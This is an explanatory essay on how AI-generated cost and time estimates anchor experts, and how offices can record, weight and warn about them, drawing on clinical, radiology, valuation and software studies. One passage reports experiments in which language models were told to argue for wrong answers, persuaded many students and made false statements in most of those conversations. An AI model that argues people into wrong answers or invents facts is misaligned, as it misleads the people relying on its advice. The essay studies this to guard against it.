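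Engineers are most likely to anchor on the AI's estimate when they see it before making their own, and this order leaves no initial estimate to measure the shift from. Recording the engineer's estimate first provides that baseline, but the engineer may then cling to it. Having the engineer and the AI work separately avoids both problems, but the engineer can't learn from the AI's working or correct it.

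### Experiments that varied the order

Reading the facts before seeing a number seems to help even if nobody writes down an estimate. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made eight numerical estimates and saw an anchor either before or after the background information. When the anchor came first, estimates were on average 51 per cent as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68 per cent when the anchor came after the information. The anchors were not AI estimates. The statistics also need checking, because the paper gives an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79.

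*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known early experiment on committing to an answer before seeing AI advice. In it, 199 online workers tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately. The rest used one of three other designs, in which they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, workers followed it in 64 per cent of answers if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48 per cent under the other three designs combined. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate (56 and 57 per cent), so workers using the other designs apparently rejected some correct advice too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not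 show that deciding first works better than waiting.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had nineteen veterinary radiologists each examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers first, and eight recorded their own first. The final answers matched the AI's in 91 per cent of cases in the first group and 89 per cent in the second. These percentages are hard to interpret alone because the AI flagged only 11 per cent of the possible findings, so a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would also have agreed with it 89 per cent of the time.

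The AI's effect is easier to see near its threshold. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60 per cent or more with a red triangle. The AI-first radiologists reported 20 per cent of findings just below the threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, while the expert-first radiologists reported 25 and 40 per cent. Since the scores on either side were nearly the same, the triangle probably caused much of the extra increase in the AI-first group.

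The order made almost no difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. The AI-first group reported 67 per cent of the critical findings the AI flagged, and the expert-first group reported 65 per cent. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent for the AI-first group and 90 per cent for the expert-first group, so the order changed how often people followed the AI much more than how often they were right.

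In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Physicians who started with the AI's answers scored 85 per cent. Those who recorded their own answers first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's and 82 per cent afterwards. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

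The two groups did not receive the same advice, so this result may not count against recording an estimate first. Expert-first physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had not seen a physician's answers. This happened even though the AI was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's, as Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) explained in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also found that clinicians' input influences a model's advice. The expert-first physicians may have done slightly worse because the AI's second opinion partly repeated their own. An office can avoid this by keeping the recorded estimate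 out of the prompt.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), residents consulted the AI during their reasoning and junior specialists consulted it afterward. Diagnoses improved substantially in both groups, but because the groups also differed in seniority, comparing them does not isolate the effect of timing.

Evidence on numerical answers is older and comes from laypeople. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the AI's and then revised it. Fogliato and colleagues call that gain marginal and mention a similar experiment by Fogliato that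 found no difference. In Agudo's experiments, laypeople judged defendants' guilt less accurately when they saw a wrong AI assessment first. However, the AI's errors can't affect an answer given before people see its assessment, so the advantage of answering first matters only if it remains after they revise.

The ideal test would ask professionals for numerical estimates and randomise whether they gave them before or after seeing an AI's number. Each experiment above lacks at least one of these features, as does the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which every participant worked alone first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a January 2026 study of face matching, describes the evidence for deciding first as "preliminary" and recommends tests in other fields. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably makes people less likely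 to follow it when it is wrong, but nobody has shown that it reliably makes professionals' final estimates more accurate.

### The first estimate as an anchor

Once an engineer has written down £48 million, that number can act as an anchor too. The clearest sign of this risk comes from the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers. After seeing them, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5 per cent of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

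They would have done better to change more of their answers. The AI was right on 94 per cent of findings, and their final answers were right on 90 per cent. The two disagreed on 11 per cent, so the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. This looks like underreliance, even though "right" here means that the AI agreed with at least half of an earlier group of radiologists, and the researchers had chosen X-rays on which that group often disagreed.

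The radiologists often spent little time on the AI's answers, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening work they have just finished. The written answer may therefore not be the cause.

A study with numerical answers has the same ambiguity. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues asked 257 business students in South Korea to each rate the credit of 30 companies on a 20-point scale. After giving each rating, the students saw one from a more accurate AI and could revise their own. They agreed to revise in 2,520 of 7,710 cases. A larger gap between the two ratings made them more willing to revise, but when they did, they stayed relatively closer to their original rating. Greater movement towards the AI's rating was associated with greater accuracy.

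Lee and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the initial estimate. But no group saw the AI's rating first, so the students may have just trusted their own analysis. Giving less weight to advice that is far from one's own estimate can also be rational. The procedure also discouraged small changes, because students could alter a rating only after answering "yes" when asked whether they would accept the AI's advice and change their estimate. A better test would give everyone the same time with the documents, have a random half write down an estimate, and then show everyone the AI's number.

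People sometimes change an answer even after recording it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 expert-first cases after the physician saw the AI's answers, and fell in 12. Those physicians received a comparison of the two sets of diagnoses with comments on each, and had to revise or keep their answers, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores. The second step might therefore be more useful if the office shows the engineer where the two estimates differ (steel, labour, deck area) and requires a decision on each difference. This is an inference from two studies that also differed in many other ways.

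### What it costs in time

Recording the expert's estimate first adds little measured time. Physicians in the trial averaged 688 seconds per case when working expert-first and 631 when working AI-first, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers removed six expert-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, that group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. This comparison is less trustworthy because it drops people from only one group. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference either. The median times per X-ray in their two groups were 139 and 152 seconds, but individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a substantial increase in time.

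People may resist the extra step even if it is quick. The radiologists who saw the AI's estimate first found the AI useful for 36 per cent of images, compared with 17 per cent for those who recorded their own estimate first. The second group also rated it much lower for speed. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that best reduced overreliance also got the worst ratings.

These tasks took a few minutes, and the professionals would have done them anyway. If an engineer needs three days for an unaided bridge estimate and half a day to check an AI's, getting the engineer's estimate first takes three and a half days in total instead of half a day. The engineer's office could instead ask for a rough estimate after an hour with the drawings. It would be less accurate than the three-day estimate, so it would deserve less weight, but the AI's number would not have influenced it.

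### Ten experts and one AI

The order matters more for a panel, because everyone who sees the same AI estimate takes in the same error. Suppose ten engineers estimate a bridge, each with an error whose standard deviation is £20 million, and the AI's error has a standard deviation of £10 million. If every engineer gives the AI a weight of *w* and the office averages their final estimates, the error variance is

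V(*w*) = (1 − *w*)² × *s*E² / *k* + *w*² × *s*A²

where *k* is the number of experts, *s*E the standard deviation of each expert's error and *s*A that of the AI's. Averaging divides the experts' part by *k* because their errors partly cancel. It does nothing to the AI's part, because the same error is in every answer.

| Weight on the AI | Error variance of one engineer | Error variance of the panel's average | Standard deviation between engineers (£ million) |
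|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.29 | 210 | 28.6 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 35.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 65.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

For one engineer working alone, the best weight is 0.8. If all ten use it, each becomes much more accurate, but their average is worse than if none of them had seen the AI. The best weight for the panel is

*w* = (*s*E² / *k*) / (*s*E² / *k* + *s*A²) = 40 / 140 = 0.29

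An office that scores its engineers individually therefore rewards them for relying on the AI more than is best for the panel. People's usual reluctance to take advice happens to suit this panel well. If the engineers give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.37, the average for advice described neutrally, the variance is 29.6, close to the minimum.

The formula assumes that all the estimates are unbiased, that the engineers are equally accurate and put the same weight on the AI, and that all the errors are independent, both between engineers and between the engineers and the AI. The least realistic assumption is that the engineers' errors are independent of each other, since engineers read the same price lists and remember the same projects. If the correlation between any two engineers' errors is 0.3, the variance of their unaided average is 148 instead of 40, and the best weight on the AI rises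 to 0.60. If the engineers all make the same errors, their average is no more accurate than a single engineer's estimate, and the best weight is again 0.8.

Separate work suits a panel best, because the office can average the engineers' unaided estimates and then add the AI's estimate once. If the engineers average £44 million and the AI estimates £51 million, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.29 produces a combined estimate of about £46 million. The office can do the same after expert-first work if it kept the initial estimates. If it has only the final estimates, it can't recover the unaided average without knowing how far each engineer moved.

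### Agreement after seeing the same number

The table's last column shows that anchoring can also make the engineers' average look more accurate than it is. With a weight of 0.8, the standard deviation between their answers is only £4 million. Someone who treated those answers as ten independent opinions would calculate a standard error of £1.3 million for their average, but its typical error is £8.1 million. The engineers agree mainly because each has moved most of the way to the same number, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of that number.

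Courts could face this problem with damages experts, who estimate for a court how much money one side has lost. Each side usually hires its own. Balisagar (2026), in *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?*, argues that a court can judge how uncertain the loss is from the gap between two independent experts' estimates. If both experts have consulted the same AI, or different ones trained on much the same material, the gap may narrow without the loss becoming any more certain. His example is a breached ten-year oil and gas contract, where changing the assumed price per barrel by a few dollars can change the claim by several hundred million dollars.

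Suppose the two experts and the AI are as accurate as the engineers and the AI above. Without the AI, the experts' estimates typically differ by £28 million, and their midpoint is typically off by £14.1 million. If both experts give the same AI's estimate a weight of 0.8, the typical gap falls to £5.7 million and the midpoint's typical error to £8.5 million. The court gets a more accurate figure, but a judge who uses the gap to gauge its accuracy will be far too confident, because the gap has shrunk by 80 per cent and the error by only 40 per cent.

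Balisagar says that nobody has yet measured such a narrowing in expert evidence, and that experts will still differ for other reasons, including different instructions from their clients. The radiologists' results offer limited support for his concern. They agreed with each other more after AI-first work than after expert-first work, but their accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 after AI-first work and 0.49 after expert-first work, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

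### The record to keep

For each estimate, the office should keep five things. The example uses the bridge with a 9,000-square-metre deck, where the AI took the area from an old drawing.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Initial estimate | £48 million, probably between £35 million and £61 million, saved before the engineer opened the AI's answer |
| Reasons | 9,000 square metres at about £5,300 per square metre, based on past bridges |
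| AI's output and the prompt | The complete answer (£40 million), the question, the documents supplied, the model's name and the date |
| Final estimate | £49 million |
| Reason for the change | The AI used 7,200 square metres; the correct area gives £50 million; equal weight on both estimates |

This record would be misleading without its last entry. The engineer went from £48 million to £49 million after seeing the AI's estimate of £40 million, which gives a weight on advice of −0.13, as if they had reacted against the estimate. The weight is 0.5 when calculated with the corrected AI estimate of £50 million.

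Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding, much as judges explain departures from sentencing guidelines. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing becomes the easier way to finish the form. The office should ask for a reason whether the engineer revises the estimate towards the AI's, revises it away or leaves it unchanged.

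The record should include the prompt because it may have contained the engineer's own guess, which would make the AI's agreement much weaker evidence. Balisagar also wants senior experts to review the questions asked of the AI as closely as its answers, since a fluent answer doesn't show what a narrow question left out.

The initial estimate needs a time stamp, because otherwise an engineer in a hurry can fill it in after seeing the AI's. In the physicians' trial, all six people who didn't follow the instructions were in the expert-first group. Some of them pasted in only the case, without their own answers, which probably gave them a more independent second opinion.

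Balisagar points out that rules on disclosing AI use reveal that an expert used a tool, but not which opinions the tool may have kept experts from reaching, because the reports they would have written without it don't exist. A saved initial estimate is a short version of that missing report. If the standard deviation of ten engineers' estimates falls from £20 million initially to £4 million in their final estimates, the office can see how much the range of opinion narrowed and can check the engineers' stated reasons to find out whether new facts or the AI's number caused the change.

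## Warnings, training and arguing against the number

An office worried that an AI's estimate will pull its engineers' estimates toward it may warn the engineers. Warnings can take several forms, and some work better than others.

| Measure | What the engineer reads or does |
|---|---|
| Warning about anchoring | Reads that numbers people have seen can influence their estimates |
| Notice of possible error | Reads that this estimate may be wrong |
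| Accuracy statement | Reads that the AI has typically been off by 15 per cent on past bridges |
| Arguing against the number | Writes down reasons why the estimate may be wrong |

Researchers usually judge warnings, training and arguing against the number by whether people's answers end up further from it. A measure that made engineers ignore good AI estimates would also pass that test.

### Telling people about anchoring

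In 1996, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published an experiment in which they gave people different warnings about anchoring. They asked 408 students at the University of Virginia, all of whom knew little about the subject, how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most first received an ID number on a sticky note and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. Some also read a warning that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, along with an example and a request not to let this happen.

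The researchers varied what the warning said about the direction of the effect and when people read it.

| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Saw no ID number | 219 |
| Read beforehand that large numbers raise estimates (three versions) | 487, 501 and 539 |
| Read beforehand, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| Estimated before reading any warning | 745 |

The last group then read a warning and could change their answers. They lowered their estimates significantly, but not enough to remove the anchoring effect. Every group that saw an ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that saw none, and the warned groups did not differ significantly from an unwarned group that also saw one.

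This result does not prove that warnings don't work, though people often cite it as proof. If the 745 is typical of unwarned students, the correct warnings removed a little under half of the effect. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment had at best an even chance of detecting a warning that halved a typical anchoring effect. A partial benefit would also fit the later finding that debiasing attempts reduce anchoring on average.

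Wilson and his colleagues explained the failure by arguing that people can correct a bias only if they want to, know that it is affecting them, know its direction and size, and are able to make the correction. The best of these warnings gave the direction but not the size. The warnings also failed to persuade students that they themselves were affected. On average, the students thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves. Those who said it had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 among students who never saw a number.

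The students given the false warning thought a large number would lower their estimates, so they apparently raised them to compensate. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although their answers were anonymous. Either way, people seem to correct in whichever direction a warning implies, so an office that writes its own warnings can make its engineers' estimates worse if it is wrong about the direction of an AI's error.

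### Anchors that people supply themselves

Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that warnings work for some anchors and not for others. According to a conference poster by Norris (2019), they asked people at a large Boston-area railway station twelve questions. Six came with a number, and the other six were meant to make people think of a number themselves. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka could start from that of water, 0 °C, and adjust downwards. A warning made people adjust further from the numbers they had thought of, but not from the numbers they were given.

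Epley and Gilovich attributed this to two mechanisms. Adjusting from one's own starting point takes effort, and a warning can prompt more effort. A supplied number brings to mind facts that fit it, and people can't correct for that by trying harder. On this account, a warning might help a transport official who starts from last year's budget but not one who starts from an AI's estimate.

Later studies cast doubt on the first half of that claim. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to replicate related work by the same researchers. The first, in 2021, found evidence against the idea that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors. The second, in 2024, had mixed results, but its title states that forewarning does not moderate anchoring. The explanation also depends on the insufficient adjustment model, which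 Röseler and colleagues reject in its present form.

The two kinds of anchor might also differ because people who start from water's freezing point to estimate vodka's know to adjust downward, but people given a number often can't tell whether it is too high or too low. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons and colleagues (2010) tested whether this uncertainty matters. Motivating people to be accurate moved their estimates further from both supplied and self-generated anchors when they were sure which way to adjust, but not when they were unsure.

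Suppose an engineer sees an AI estimate of £60 million, lowers it to £52 million and is then asked to think harder. If the engineer doesn't know whether £60 million is too high, the extra thought may produce reasons to go back up as well as reasons to go further down. An engineer who knows that the estimate is based on the wrong, more expensive foundations has a reason to keep lowering it. The results from Simmons and his colleagues suggest that a warning to be careful is of little use unless the engineer also knows what might be wrong with the estimate. However, they varied motivation rather than warnings, and a larger adjustment isn't necessarily more accurate.

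### Telling people that the number may be wrong

Many AI products carry a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that used a similar notice, though the questions had two possible answers instead of numerical ones. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, which could be correct or incorrect.

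Before the conversations, participants read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. They also knew from the consent form that the study involved some deception. The researchers revealed only at the end that the adviser had instructions to argue for set answers. The warning was therefore about as strong as the usual notice on an AI product, and much weaker than one that disclosed those instructions.

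This gave little protection in the third experiment, which had 420 students. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95 per cent confidence on average. The table gives the percentage of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| | Assistant right in the first four conversations | Assistant wrong in the first four conversations |
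|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who were not shown the correct answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times at least as often as one that had been right four times (the 10-point difference could be chance). An earlier experiment also gave no feedback and used questions that participants were unsure about. Assistants that had always been wrong persuaded 89 per cent of participants, who suspected that these assistants made more errors than the accurate ones but followed them just as often.

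Everyone read the notice, so the experiments cannot measure its effect. Without it, people might have followed the assistant even more. The experiments do show that people can still be very easily misled after reading such a notice. The percentages don't carry over to weights on advice, because an engineer who estimates a cost can move part of the way towards the AI's figure.

Seeing the correct answers helped students when the assistant had a bad record, but made them more likely to follow a wrong answer from an assistant with a good record. That was reasonable, since an adviser that has been right four times out of four deserves some trust. Students learned from the feedback how far to trust the assistant in general, but it didn't help them notice that the fifth answer was wrong.

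Removing the AI's arguments had a larger effect. Some students couldn't question the assistant and saw only a message naming one answer as correct. In the fifth round, 17 per cent of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. But the bare message also led students to reject more good advice. In the first four rounds, among students who got no feedback, 81 per cent of those who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer when it argued for the right one, and 48 per cent did when it argued for the wrong one. With the bare message, 25 per cent switched when the assistant was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong.

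A general notice about numerical estimates could have the same drawback. Suppose an engineer's estimates are typically off by £20 million, the AI's are typically off by £10 million on ordinary bridges and £60 million on unusual ones, and all errors are independent. The engineer normally gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, and a notice that it may be wrong halves this to 0.2. The table compares the effect of this notice with that of telling the engineer how accurate the AI is on each kind of bridge, assuming the engineer then uses the justified weight.

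| What the engineer reads | Weight on the AI | Typical error, ordinary bridges (£ million) | Typical error, unusual bridges (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 12.6 | 26.8 |
| The estimate may be wrong | 0.2 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| Accuracy for that kind of bridge | 0.8 or 0.1 | 8.9 | 19.0 |

The general notice helps on unusual bridges and hurts on ordinary ones. It reduces the average squared error only if more than about 24 per cent of the office's bridges are unusual. The weights in this example are invented. To measure a real notice's effect, a researcher would have to show it to a random half of the engineers and give both halves a mix of accurate and poor AI estimates.

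### Telling people how accurate the source is

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, varied whether people were shown how accurate their adviser was. The adviser was an algorithm, a human expert or a system that combined the two. People expected the combined system to be the most accurate, but this expectation did not make them use its advice more. Showing people accuracy information increased their use of advice from every source, and they made more use of the more accurate sources.

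An accuracy statement is therefore different from a warning. It can raise the weight people give to an AI's estimate, which helps if they were giving it too little. But an engineer cannot identify a bad estimate from the average error for all bridges, so the statement could also increase the influence of the occasional bad estimate from a good system, as feedback did in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues.

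The effect is not reliable in every setting. General practitioners who read about the accuracy of a cancer risk calculator gave its estimates no more weight than other doctors did. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers, some better than the participant and some worse. Their answers improved, but less than they could have, partly because they took too little account of how the advisers differed and gave their own judgement too much weight.

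One likely reason is that people need to know their own accuracy as well as the adviser's. Suppose an engineer reads that the AI's typical error is £10 million and believes their own is also £10 million. Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 then seems right. If the engineer's typical error is really £20 million, the justified weight is 0.8, and using 0.5 gives a typical error of £11.2 million instead of £8.9 million. An office that has kept its engineers' initial estimates can compare their typical error with the AI's.

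The accuracy figure must also be true for the project at hand. A developer's figure for bridges in general could mislead an engineer about a bridge on soft ground, much as an overstated figure misled online workers in experiments by Rastogi and colleagues.

### Software and training for property valuers

Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), in *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, combined a warning with software that guided people through the valuation. In their experiment, 42 South African valuers and 46 students valued a fictitious office building in Cape Town. The documents mentioned an anonymous appraiser's valuation of R11 million, which the researchers had deliberately set low. About half the participants used a plain spreadsheet, and the rest used a version with charts of comparable rents, ratings for the quality of each source and checks on implausible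 entries.

The second version ended by explaining the anchoring effect and showing a slider. It asked people who thought the R11 million had unduly influenced them to move their valuation "to the RIGHT, AWAY from the anchor". Of the 41 people who saw this, 16 (3 valuers and 13 students) changed their valuation, and 9 of those 16 moved it towards the anchor.

Evans and colleagues suspect that the warning confused people. The screen may also have contributed to the problem, because it listed other values for comparison, and these can become new anchors. In the example they print, the participant's valuation is R14 million and the estimated replacement cost is R13 million. Someone who lowered that valuation may have been responding to the replacement cost, which is better evidence than an anonymous appraiser's figure.

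The researchers concluded that the software can help reduce anchoring, particularly among novices, but their evidence is thin. They did not measure anchoring directly, and took a changed valuation after the warning as a sign of earlier anchoring. People who have just read that they may be biased might change their answer even if they had not been anchored. Valuations varied slightly less with the guided version (a standard deviation of R1.98 million, against R2.16 million), but the difference was far from statistically significant. The average valuation was R13.37 million with the guided version and R13.91 million with the plain one, so the guided group was slightly closer to the anchor, though this too could easily be chance. Because the building was fictitious, nobody can say which group was more accurate.

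Earlier tests of such software, summarised by Evans and colleagues, had mixed results. In 2000, George, Duffy and Ahuja found that their system did not weaken the effect of a listing price and that a warning alone was not enough. Tidwell and Gallimore reported in 2014 that access to a database of property sales seemed to reduce anchoring on a previous expert's opinion. In a 2017 German study, on which the South African one was based, Lausberg and Dust tested a warning with a slider separately from the full software. The full version produced more accurate and less scattered valuations, while the results with only the warning were less convincing. Software that leads valuers to compare more evidence therefore looks more promising than a warning by itself. Better evidence about rents and sales should also discourage people less than a warning does from using a good estimate, because they can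 use it to confirm the number as well as to reject it.

Formal education may matter too. In *Anchor effects in appraisals*, Palm and Bengtsson (2026) randomly gave students at two Swedish universities a low or a high anchor in their final property valuation exams, before the students valued a property from comparable sales. The anchor significantly affected students from social science backgrounds, who were training in estate agency or property management, but had no significant effect on engineering students specialising in surveying. Palm and Bengtsson attribute this difference to the emphasis on models in engineering courses. Students who calculate a value step by step from the sales have less need of a starting number.

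But a significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. If high anchors raised one group's valuations by 8 per cent and the other's by 4 per cent, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, only the first effect would be significant, yet the 4-point difference could easily be chance. Students also choose their degrees, so those who become engineers may have been more comfortable with calculation from the start. The study compares existing programmes and does not test whether a course in quantitative reasoning would make an estate agent harder to anchor.

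Training aimed directly at the bias would go further than a warning. According to Evans and colleagues, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982 that people should first get a general warning, then an explanation of the direction and extent of the bias, then feedback and finally, if necessary, training and coaching. Wilson's students were told nothing beyond the direction of the bias. An office with good records could give its engineers feedback, for example by telling one of them, "you gave accurate AI estimates a weight of 0.3 when 0.7 would have been best, and poor ones 0.3 when 0.1 would have been best". This engineer would learn that they relied too little on accurate estimates and too much on poor ones, and that they need to distinguish better between the two. None of these studies tested such feedback.

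### Arguing against the number

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that car experts asked to list arguments against an anchor price were less affected by it than others were. The researchers explained this by selective accessibility, in which the anchor brings certain facts to mind more readily. Unlike a general warning to be careful, listing objections brings up other facts to set against these and gives experts a way to use what they know.

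Suppose an AI estimates that a bridge will cost £60 million. An engineer thinks of the difficult riverbed and a similar bridge that overran its budget, and settles on £52 million. When asked to argue against the AI's figure, the engineer remembers that the deck is a standard design and that two comparable bridges came in under budget, and lowers the estimate to £46 million. This reduces the error from £10 million to £4 million if the bridge ends up costing £42 million, but increases it from £8 million to £14 million if the bridge costs £60 million.

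The car experiment is evidence that arguing against a number weakens its influence, but it may also weaken influence that is justified. A resourceful engineer can find objections to a good estimate as well as a bad one. Evans and colleagues mention a warning by Richard Larrick, who studies decision-making, that relying too heavily on this technique may reduce accuracy or lead people to believe the deliberately one-sided case they have made.

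A more balanced version would ask the engineer for the best reason the AI's estimate might be too high and the best reason it might be too low. Each reason should point to something the engineer can check, such as a quantity, a price or a missing item. An objection that the figure merely "seems high" adds nothing to the engineer's own estimate, so it shouldn't lower the weight given to the AI's. These refinements are inferences from how the method is supposed to work.

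An AI may make false statements when asked to argue against its own number. The analysts in the farm study, for example, might have asked it to make the case for the other method. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations when assigned a wrong answer, compared with 7 per cent when assigned a right one. The researchers had explicitly allowed the models to make things up, so an ordinary assistant may do so less. But a model told to attack an accurate estimate has the same difficulty, because few true arguments are available. Engineers should therefore write their own reasons before they read the AI's, and check any fact that the AI adds.

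### A warning to show with an AI estimate

The following notice applies these findings to an invented bridge. The AI originally estimated £42 million.

> The AI estimate is £46 million in 2026 prices, excluding land and tax. On our last 24 road bridges, the system's corrected estimates were typically off by 15 per cent, and our engineers' own first estimates by 20 per cent. Final costs were on average 10 per cent higher than the system's uncorrected estimates. The £46 million already includes this 10 per cent, so it does not need to be added again. The estimate does not account for the August ground survey or the gas main that the contractor must move. Before you decide, we ask you to write down the best reason why £46 million may be too high and the best reason why it may be too low.

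The accuracy line has some experimental support, because explicit accuracy information changed how much people used advice. The experiments described here did not test whether adding the engineers' own accuracy helps, although the formula for the justified weight requires it. If the errors are independent, 15 per cent for the AI and 20 per cent for the engineers imply a weight of about 0.64 on the AI's estimate. The office could print that weight too, but engineers might then apply it even when they know something the AI doesn't.

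The notice states the direction of the error because Wilson found that people correct in the direction they are given, and Simmons and colleagues found that effort helps when people know which way to adjust. Both studies used ordinary anchors. The notice also states the size of the error because Wilson's students didn't know how far to correct, and the office makes the correction itself so that the engineer doesn't have to guess. No one has tested whether people obey an instruction not to correct twice. If the record is short or mixed, the office should say that it doesn't know the direction, since stating the wrong one can do harm.

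The suggestion to list missing inputs is also an inference. People tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't, so a reminder of what it lacks might help. But engineers could overreact to a long list, or assume that the AI had considered everything not on it. The request for reasons adapts the method used with car experts, who argued in only one direction.

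None of these experiments tested the whole notice. An office could test it on finished projects by attaching it to a random half of the AI estimates and showing the rest without it. The notice is working if it lowers the weight engineers give to poor estimates, say from 0.5 to 0.2, and leaves the weight on accurate ones at 0.6. If both weights fall by 0.3, it has only made the engineers trust the AI less, regardless of accuracy.

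## Cost, timeline, casualty and probability estimates worked through

Suppose an official moves halfway from their own figure to an AI's. Halfway is fairly clear for a road budget, but for a death toll it depends on whether one counts in persons or multiples, and for a small probability on whether one uses percentage points or odds. The quantities also differ in how soon their actual values become known, and until an office knows its own and the AI's past errors, it can't use them to calculate how much weight the AI's figure should get. Working time is a good place to start, because researchers can ask people how long a job will take and then time them doing it.

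### Hours of software work

Erik Løhre, a psychologist at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, studied how 381 professional software developers estimated the time needed for programming jobs. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* reports two of his experiments. In one, developers who first considered whether a searchable library system would take less than ten hours estimated 30 hours, while those who saw no number estimated about 60. In the other, developers considered whether 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person, would be enough to write a program that displayed information on maps. Nearly all of them thought it would, but they estimated 160 hours on average, four times the 40 hours that other developers gave. Simula's *Erik Løhre successfully defended his PhD* calls the 1,000-hour anchor "absurdly high".

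*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a similar experiment in which software professionals read that a customer expected a job to take 4, 40 or 800 hours, with instructions to disregard the customer's figure. For both experiments, the table shows how far each anchor moved the typical estimate, as a share of the distance to the anchor.

| Anchor (hours) | Estimate without an anchor | Estimate with the anchor | Share of distance, in hours | Share of distance, in logarithms |
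|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 160 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 800 | 160 | 300 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 160 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Low anchors look several times as powerful as high ones when measured in hours, mostly because a low anchor can be at most 160 hours below an estimate of 160, while a high one can be any distance above it. The shares are much closer on a logarithmic scale, which treats halving and doubling as equal steps. The customer's 4 hours had the largest share in hours but the smallest on the logarithmic scale. It still lowered the estimate more than the plausible 40 hours did, so its absurdity did little to protect the developers from its influence.

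Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report another experiment in which a customer's expectation strongly affected professionals' estimates, even though the professionals knew that the customer had no competence in estimating. They denied that it had affected them or thought the effect was small.

Effects seem to be weaker when companies are paid to estimate. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a field experiment in which Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, the strongest effect came from a sentence asking for completion within three weeks of the start. Companies that read it estimated fewer hours of work, although a short deadline usually requires a larger team, which spends more hours on coordination. An AI's completion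 date could similarly distort an expert's estimate of a different quantity, the hours of work.

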